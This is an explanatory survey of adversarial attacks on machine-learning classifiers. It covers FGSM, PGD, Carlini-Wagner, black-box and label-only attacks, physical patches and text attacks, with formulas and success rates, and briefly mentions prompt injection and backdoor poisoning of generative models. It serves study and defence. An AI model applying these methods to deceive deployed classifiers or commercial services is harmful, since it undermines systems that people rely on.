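# Adversarial attacks on classifiers and generative models, and how generated data is manipulated

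## Two kinds of model and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail or leak something its owner wanted to keep secret. The attacker may alter the model's inputs, alter the data it learns from, or query it until its outputs reveal what it learned. These attacks work because a model's behaviour comes from statistics over data, so anyone who can influence the data or the inputs can influence the behaviour. Ordinary hacking, by contrast, relies on weaknesses that any computer system can have, such as a stolen password or a flaw in server software.

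Research on the subject has grown quickly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, attributes the growth to a lack of security guarantees. Modern cryptography often relies on methods proven secure under stated conditions, but no such proof exists for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

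### What a classifier learns and what a generator learns

Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, each with the correct label, and trains two models on them.

One kind of model is a classifier, also called a discriminative model. It learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. For a new photograph it might output 0.97 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". It needs only the features that separate the two animals, which may not be the features a person would use. If every dog in the training photographs stood on grass and every cat on carpet, the model could tell them apart by the amount of green in the picture. If all possible photographs are points in a space, a boundary runs between the region the model labels "cat" and the region it labels "dog". Vassilev and colleagues describe discriminative models as learning only this decision boundary. Their examples include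 logistic regression, support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which pass small pattern detectors across an image.

The other is a generator, or generative model. It learns the distribution of the photographs themselves, p(x), and produces new samples from it. If users can ask for a cat or a dog, it learns p(x|y), the distribution of images for each label. Should a fifth of the cats in the collection be ginger, about a fifth of the generated cats ought to be ginger too, and if the ginger ones mostly lie on sofas, so should their generated counterparts. This is a larger task than classification. By Bayes' rule,

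p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

so anyone who knew the distribution of images for each label, and how common each label was, could work out the classifier's answer. The reverse does not hold, since a boundary between cats and dogs contains no recipe for drawing either.

The two kinds of model also fail differently. A classifier's error is visible in a single case, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". An attacker can make a generator produce far too many black cats, but no single picture of a black cat is an error. The fault is visible only when someone counts the black cats across many samples and compares the result with the original collection.

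### Four types of generator

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the photograph from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. A plain autoencoder only learns to copy, but a variational autoencoder also keeps the codes close to a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve. A user can then draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new photograph.

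A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the real collection. In the original formulation they pull one quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real photographs x in the first term and over random numbers z in the second. The discriminator raises the total by telling real from generated images, and the generator lowers it by producing images that pass as real. The discriminator is a classifier with the labels "real" and "generated".

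Vassilev and colleagues divide a diffusion model into a forward process, a reverse process and a sampling procedure. The forward process adds random noise to a training photograph, step by step, until only noise remains. A network learns the reverse process, typically by estimating the noise in a noisy image so that the software can subtract it. To sample a new photograph, the software starts with pure noise and applies the reverse steps. Text-to-image systems also give the network a written description, which guides each step.

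A language model generates text, for instance captions for the photographs. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns the probability of each token given those before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. No one has to label the training text, because the next token serves as the correct answer. Each choice of token is a classification over the whole vocabulary, which is one reason classifiers and generators overlap. NIST divides AI by use into "predictive" and "generative". Most predictive models are discriminative, but people also use generative models for predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

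### Loss, gradients and the size of a change

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. Classifiers usually use −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label for the input x. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.03 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, and about 3.5 if it gives "cat" a probability of only 0.03.

The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each number the loss depends on, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. During training, software uses the slopes for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more photographs. The loss also depends on the pixels, so an attacker can leave the parameters alone and compute the slopes for the pixels to find which to brighten and which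 to darken so that the model does worse.

How much the attacker may change is a separate matter, and it needs a measure. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. Two measures, or norms, are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered image: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

A perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits the size of the attacker's change δ, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker shifts every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the L-infinity norm is about 0.004 and the L2 norm is about 1.52. If the attacker instead changes one value from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The first change is much smaller than the second by L-infinity but larger by L2, so an epsilon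 is meaningless unless its norm is given. Neither norm measures what people notice. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left can produce a large value in both, even though a viewer would see the same subject. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker has to replace whole characters or words and try to preserve the meaning.

### Stage, knowledge and aim

Attacks can happen during training, during use, or across both stages. During training, an attacker can add or change some of the photographs or their labels (data poisoning), tamper with the model's parameters (model poisoning), or alter the training code. Once the model is finished and in use, a stage NIST calls deployment, an attacker can alter the photographs people submit to it (evasion), or send it queries and study the answers. Backdoor attacks need both stages. The attacker makes the model associate a pattern,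 called the trigger, with a chosen output during training, and later puts the trigger into an input.

Generative models give attackers more opportunities during both training and use. Developers often train a general model on material from many websites, and other organisations then adapt it to particular jobs, which means many parties handle the data and parameters. In use, the system may read web pages or documents that an outsider controls. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a hostile sentence in a document can act as an instruction.

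Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This is a strong assumption about any real attacker, but researchers use it to test how a model performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees neither parameters nor gradients and can often only submit inputs and read outputs. An attacker learns more from the output "cat, 0.97" than from "cat", because they can see how the score changes as they alter the photograph. NIST adds a gray-box category for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Publishing a model's parameters gives every attacker white-box access to that model, which they can sometimes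 also use to develop attacks on a closed one.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker wants. One goal is general failure, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. The model becomes useless or unavailable to everyone, for example because poisoned photographs have ruined its accuracy or because queries that need heavy computation have slowed it down. Another goal is a chosen error, which NIST calls an integrity violation. The model still works for most people but produces what the attacker wants in particular cases. The third goal is to steal information about the training data or the model, which is called a privacy compromise.

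Researchers also divide evasion attacks into targeted ones, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives, and untargeted ones, in which any wrong label will do. The two are the same if the only labels are "cat" and "dog", since each photograph has just one wrong label. If "fox" is also a label, getting a cat labeled "fox" is harder than getting it labeled anything other than "cat". In "targeted poisoning", "targeted" means instead that the poisoning changes the model's output on a few selected inputs.

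### The NIST categories

The table gives the categories from the index of the March 2025 taxonomy.

| What the attack violates | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning; clean-label poisoning; model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; black-box evasion; targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning; clean-label backdoors; model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
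| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Data extraction; membership inference; prompt extraction; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; training data attacks; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
| Restrictions on use (misuse) | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

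Clean-label attackers cannot change the labels of the examples they poison. Energy-latency attacks make a model use more time and power. Membership inference determines whether a given record, such as one person's cat photograph, was in the training set, while property inference reveals a fact about the whole set, such as the share of ginger cats. Prompt injection puts instructions into text that the system combines with its owner's instructions. It is indirect when the text comes from a web page or document rather than from the user. The misuse row has no counterpart for predictive models because it concerns limits that owners place on what a generator may produce.

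The index is an incomplete guide to the document. Its generative list omits model extraction, although Vassilev and colleagues include it in their diagram of generative attacks and describe a successful case against commercial language models. The diagram also has a category for fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. Supply-chain attacks appear in the index but in neither diagram. On 3 June 2025, NIST acknowledged on its web page for the document that the first page of the index contains an error, and left the correction to a later revision. That first page of the index holds the entire predictive list and the beginning of the generative one. Apart from the supply-chain row, the predictive entries match the corresponding diagram.

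*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a public draft dated 9 November 2026, is the planned successor to the March 2025 edition and keeps its arrangement by type of learning, stage, goal, capability and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model acts through software tools, and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments close on 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

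### From collected data to a downstream model

Generators make a further route possible. Imagine a company that wants a cat-and-dog classifier but owns few photographs. It buys 100,000 generated ones, with labels, from a supplier whose generator learned from pictures on the web. The sequence is then:

collected data → generator → generated data → downstream model

The supplier's generator is the upstream model and the company's classifier the downstream one. Attacks can enter at each point:

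- Collected data: an attacker poisons the web pictures or their captions before the generator trains on them.
- Generator: if the supplier obtained it from a third party, someone may already have tampered with its parameters. Once it is running, altered inputs and prompts can change what it produces, and repeated queries can draw out training photographs or help an attacker copy the model.
- Generated data: someone with access to the files can alter, remove or relabel samples before the company receives them. Even if nobody touches the files, they may reproduce a distortion that began in the collected data or the generator.
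- Downstream model: users can submit altered photographs, including ones that contain a trigger, or query the classifier for information about its training data. An attacker who cannot see the classifier may build the altered photographs on a surrogate and hope that they transfer.

The NIST index has no separate entry for poisoning that spreads through generated data. Under its definition of data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, but in this example an attacker could influence the company's training set without access to any file in it. Even if the company secured its own storage and checked every label, nearly all the black cats in its training set might, for example, wear a red collar because somebody had altered the web pictures months earlier.

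## How a small change to an input fools a classifier

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a finished classifier and a photograph that it labels correctly, say one of a cat, and searches for an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1

where x is the original photograph, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. The second condition keeps every pixel value within the range that an image file can hold. With only two labels, the answer changes once the loss passes 0.69, where the probability of the correct label drops below one half. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out, most earlier attacks are approximate ways of solving this one problem.

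### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels in the neighbourhood of x. If that were exactly true, the best use of an L-infinity budget would be to shift every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, even where the slope is slight:

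x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1. The attack needs only one gradient computation per input, so it is fast enough to run on a whole dataset. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the gradient of L(x, t) instead and subtracts its sign.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. A network that normally misreads about 1% of digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change this large is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. Another network misclassified 87.15% of small colour pictures altered with ε = 0.1.

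### Why many tiny changes add up

A classifier simple enough to check by hand shows where the power of the method comes from. Suppose the model computes a linear score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture is again a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 150,528. The weights have an average absolute value m of 0.001, and the budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

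The gradient of the score is just the list of weights. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by ε. A single value contributes only about 0.00003 to the result, but all the contributions point the same way:

ε · m · n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

Now suppose that someone shifts every value by the same amount but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Roughly half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical size of what remains is

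ε · m · √n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.012

A photograph with a score of 3 is a confident "cat": under the usual conversion to probabilities, the model gives it 0.95. The signed change takes the score to about −1.7, which makes it a "dog" with a probability of 0.85. The coin-toss change leaves the score between 2.9 and 3.1 in practically every case. In fact the attacker has budget to spare, since a shift of 6/255 would already have been enough. (The sums ignore pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.)

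The two effects grow in proportion to n and √n, so the signed change is √n times as strong as the random one. That is 28 times for a digit image with 784 values, 55 times for a small colour picture with 3,072 values, and 388 times for the photograph. The attacker's advantage over a random change therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", showed this gap between deliberate changes and random noise before anyone explained it this way. Deliberate changes to images of digits, typically about 0.06 per pixel, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

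Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. Their main evidence is that FGSM, which assumes linearity, works so well. On a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens, where FGSM gives the exact solution, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Several smaller steps

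FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original photograph, and those slopes may have changed by the time the pixels have moved the full distance ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this limit in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* when they attacked a classifier on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at an ε of 2/255, but raising ε as far as 32/255 barely reduced accuracy further.

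Their remedy was to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. This is the iterated method, or I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each value separately. If a pixel began at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a value of 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. For the L2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

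The extra steps help on a real network because its gradient changes as the input changes. They would achieve nothing on a linear classifier, where the gradient is the same everywhere. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. FGSM's single step succeeded on 49.2% of the photographs, while ten steps of 1.6/255 succeeded on 99.6%.

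Ten steps of that size can only just reach the edge of the budget, so the projection changes almost nothing. It matters more in longer attacks. Mądry and colleagues took up to 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. They began each attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the photograph itself, which lets an attacker try again from a different point if one attempt gets stuck. Most researchers mean this version when they refer to projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attack raises the loss instead of lowering it.

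Starting the attack from more random points seems to gain little. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points for each of ten images. The attacks ended at many different altered images but reached nearly the same losses. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though ten images can't establish that. The number of steps clearly matters. A network that the team had trained to resist such attacks was 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its accuracy under twenty-step PGD by about ten points.

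### The smallest change that succeeds

The methods so far fix a budget and make the loss as large as possible within it. Szegedy and colleagues had originally posed the problem the other way round, by choosing a wrong label t and looking for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a much more effective way to solve that version:

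minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The Zᵢ are the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. The inner maximum is the highest score among labels other than t. While that score is higher than t's, f is positive and pushes the image towards t. With κ = 0, f stays at zero once t's score matches it, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score is higher by κ.

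The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the optimisation repeatedly to search for the smallest c that works. They also rewrite each pixel value as (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so w can take any value without producing an invalid pixel value.

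The design relies on raw scores because a very confident classifier's probabilities hardly respond to a small change in the picture. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the average gradient of a probability-based loss was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c can suit both. The raw scores change much more evenly between the two images.

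The table gives their results on 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly. Each cell shows the success rate and the average L-infinity size of the successful changes. A size of 0.004 is one brightness step out of 255.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| I-FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
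| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

FGSM has a perfect score in the first column, but Wang and colleagues measured 49.2%. The two tests used different networks, and they also set the budget differently. Carlini and Wagner let each attack try many budgets for each photograph and counted it as a success if any of them worked, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed the budget at 16/255. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the budget was set.

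The Carlini-Wagner attack improves on I-FGSM more by making smaller changes than by succeeding more often. Its L2 version reached a randomly chosen label with an average L2 change of 0.96, less than half the size of the change from shifting every value in those pictures by one step. However, its L-infinity version took about ten times as long as I-FGSM, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

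### When the attacker sees only scores

All of these methods need the model's gradients. An attacker who can only send pictures to an online service has to get similar information from its outputs. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can track the gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the most likely wrong label, and try to close it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches.

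The more direct one estimates the gradient. Let g(x) be the gap. The attacker adds a small random pattern u to the picture, multiplied by a small number μ, and sees how much the gap changes. After m patterns, the estimate is

∇g(x) ≈ (1/m) Σ [(g(x + μuᵢ) − g(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

The attacker averages the patterns, counting those that widen the gap as positive and those that narrow it as negative, and the result points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker then steps in the opposite direction and projects, as in PGD. This takes far fewer queries than testing the 150,528 values of a photograph one at a time, but a rough estimate can still take many.

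Random search doesn't use the estimate. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the gap shrinks. How well this works depends largely on the kind of change. The Square Attack of 2020 alters the colour of a square patch at a random position. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) attributes the attack's success to convolutional networks being especially sensitive to square-shaped changes, and notes that starting from random vertical stripes helps considerably. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the Square Attack often needs only a few dozen queries.

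An attacker can't work out 150,528 slopes from a few dozen answers, but doesn't need all of them. In the linear example, getting 82% of the signs right would still push a score of 3 below zero. For a photograph classified less confidently, with a score of 1, 61% would be enough.

### When the attacker sees only labels

Some services return only a label. Most small changes to an image of a cat leave the label as "cat", so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, so the attacker has to work there.

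One family of attacks does this by measuring distances. The attacker picks a direction d, a list of plus and minus signs with one for each pixel value, and finds out how far the picture must move along it before the label changes:

r(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·d gets a wrong label

A binary search finds r(d) with a few queries. If the label has changed at one distance, the attacker tries half that distance, and so on. The attacker then flips the signs in one block of pixels, measures the distance again, and keeps the new signs if it has shrunk. The blocks get smaller as the attack continues, and the attack succeeds once the distance is no larger than ε.

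Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, show that this kind of sign-flipping gradually approaches the sign pattern that FGSM would have computed from the gradient. Their own attack improves on it in two ways. It chooses the starting signs from the coarse and fine patterns in the photograph, which requires no queries, and it then flips signs in groups that follow those patterns instead of in equal blocks. The average distance to a wrong label was 0.078 along their starting direction, compared with 0.363 along random noise.

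They tested the attack on a ResNet-50 with 200 photographs and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, counting any wrong label as a success. It succeeded on 55% of the photographs within 50 queries, 66% within 100, 92% within 500 and 100% within 3,000. The strongest earlier method, ADBA, succeeded on 22.5% within 50 queries and 99% within 3,000, so the new attack's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. With a limit of 3,000 queries, half of its successes took 39 or fewer. However, *Random Logit Scaling*, published six months later, still described label-only attacks as needing thousands of queries.

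Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labeling services with the same budget. The success rates were 100% on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, at an average of about 20 queries per successful attack. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easy target when a service uses thousands of labels. Kurakin and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. It would be harder for an attacker to produce a particular label.

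### Printed pictures and patches

An attacker who cannot send a file directly to the classifier may have to put the altered picture in front of a camera. Printing and photographing the picture blurs it, shifts its colours and slightly changes its angle, and any of these effects could undo a change of a few brightness steps.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them under ordinary indoor light, then cropped out the pictures and ran the classifier on them. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images, and the attack was not adjusted for the camera. When FGSM changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, the classifier correctly labeled 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of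 the photographs of their printouts. It correctly labeled 79.8% of the photographs of clean printouts.

The attacks that were stronger against image files survived printing and photographing less well. Among altered images that had fooled the classifier as files, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 12.5% of those made with FGSM, 40.4% with I-FGSM and 72.2% with an iterated attack aimed at the least likely label. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks depend on finer patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy.

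An attacker can recover much of that loss by including the printer and camera in the attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and 113 photographs taken on an iPhone 13 Pro. It calculates the classifier's loss on the photographed picture, then adjusts the file as if printing and photographing had left the pixels unchanged. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same pictures were poor at fooling the classifier when it received them as files, because the attack had fitted them to the camera. The experiment used only one phone, so it doesn't show how well the pictures would work with others.

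A patch attack gives up on small changes altogether. The attacker may alter a limited area, such as a sticker or the frame of a pair of glasses, as much as they like:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and P is the pattern printed on the patch. The attacker can't know exactly how the patch will appear to the camera, so they usually choose P to make the average loss high over many simulated positions, sizes and lighting conditions. The patch is visible, but a passer-by may take it for decoration or graffiti. Kurakin and colleagues describe an experiment from the same year in which printed glasses frames fooled face-recognition systems, and Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that classifiers mislabeled as speed-limit signs.

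In a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the number of altered pixels, changing an average of 48 out of 89,401 was enough to produce a wrong label, and an average of 410 was enough to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random. Those pixels can be anywhere in the picture, and the attack edits the image file directly. A physical patch has to keep its pixels together and still work when photographed, so it generally needs to be much larger.

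### Text

Text changes only in whole characters or words, so the attacker works with a list of permitted edits, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym or misspelling it, instead of a distance ε. There is often also a limit on how many words may change.

This removes the advantage in the linear example, where 150,528 contributions of about 0.00003 each added up to 4.7. Suppose a classifier gives a favourable film review a score of 3, and an attacker wants it classified as unfavourable after changing no more than three words. Each swap must lower the score by more than 1 on average, so the attacker must find a few words that strongly affect the score.

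There are also too many possible combinations to try them all. If a review has 20 words and each has 10 acceptable substitutes, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ versions of it, and more than a million even if only three words may change. Attackers usually search greedily, trying each one-word swap, keeping the one that lowers the score most, and repeating. This takes at most 570 trials for three words, but it can miss pairs of swaps that only work together. If the service returns scores, the attacker can save queries by first deleting each word in turn to see which ones matter.

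With white-box access, gradients still help. A language classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss has a slope for each of those numbers. If v is the embedding of the present word and v′ that of a substitute, the swap changes the loss by roughly

(v′ − v) · ∇ᵥL

The attacker can rank all the substitutes this way from one gradient computation. The formula makes the same straight-line assumption as FGSM, but replacing a whole word is a much larger step than changing a pixel by 8/255 of its range. The estimate is therefore less reliable, and the attacker has to test the best candidates on the model itself.

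Success is also harder to judge for text than for images. Replacing "good" with "passable" may flip the classifier's answer, but it also makes the review less favourable, and a person might agree with the new label. With a photograph, a small ε guarantees that the image has barely changed. For text, the only dependable check is to ask people whether the altered version still means the same thing, and a success rate calculated without that check may include altered reviews that the classifier labelled correctly.

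## Why classifiers are vulnerable and how far defences help

Researchers agree on how to find adversarial examples but not on why they exist. The main proposed causes are nearly linear networks, the large number of pixels, a shortage of training data, patterns that people overlook, and the way networks pack information into limited space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that researchers now expect several causes to contribute.

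Many of the tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values) showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change each one by up to a stated amount.

### Near-linear behaviour and high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed classifiers' vulnerability to their near-linearity, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up. If they are right, a single gradient step should often succeed, and larger images should be easier to attack. But near-linear components can't explain why two networks with the same components differ in robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another on adversarial examples. Under an L-infinity budget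 of 8/255, the first had a robust accuracy of 0.7% and the second 61.6%.

A more general argument relies on geometry. Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates, for cases where there is a limit on how densely the pictures with each label cluster in this cube. For any fixed L2 budget, almost every picture is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example once the number of dimensions is large enough. The theorem covers every way of dividing pictures among labels, including a person's, so it doesn't explain why people are harder to fool. Real photographs also occupy only a tiny part of the cube, and may cluster too densely there for the theorem to guarantee much.

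Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to one label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real pictures of one kind of object varied in about 10. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost any picture, so a small change can move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions that extended in fewer directions, down to about 250.

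The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. To sample a region, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until the network was 90% confident. A fragile network reaches that confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The high dimension and the short distance are therefore partly the same measurement.

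### Too little data

Robust classification may simply require more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses an artificial problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, in which each picture is an average picture for its label plus random noise:

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

θ is the average picture for y = +1, and σ sets the amount of noise. For suitable noise levels, one example is enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on ordinary pictures. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), accuracy under L-infinity attack requires the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. The learner's estimate of θ is slightly wrong at every pixel. These errors largely cancel on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push every pixel in the direction that exploits them.

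In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed an example in which overfitting makes a network vulnerable. The pictures are nearly all white or nearly all black, with pixel values around +1 or −1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. To memorise the wrong labels, it had to become sensitive to very small changes in the pictures.

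### Useful features that people do not notice

If adversarial examples came only from overfitting, the patterns they exploit would be useless on new pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these patterns are genuinely informative. They define a feature f as any number computed from a picture, such as how furry it is, scaled to average zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

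E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label by changing the picture slightly. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so a classifier will use such features as readily as it uses ears or tails.

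To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then slightly altered each of its training pictures until the classifier gave it a new target label. For example, the classifier might now label a picture of a dog "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They stored each altered picture with its new label, trained a new classifier on only these pictures, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

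They ran the experiment once with random target labels and once with a fixed rule that, for example, gave every dog the target label "cat". The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test pictures, including those from a second photo dataset, Restricted ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
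| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the training set for the last row, every image that looked like a dog had the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on visible features would have called the test dogs cats. The classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

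Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the attack may also add faint traces of visible features. Goh estimated that these traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. They are less likely to explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, because the original animal's visible features then point to the wrong answer.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new classifier can learn from. The attack pushed one network towards predicting the target label while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran used these images in the relabeling experiment, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed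 all adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing every "bug" would still leave the features for attackers to exploit.

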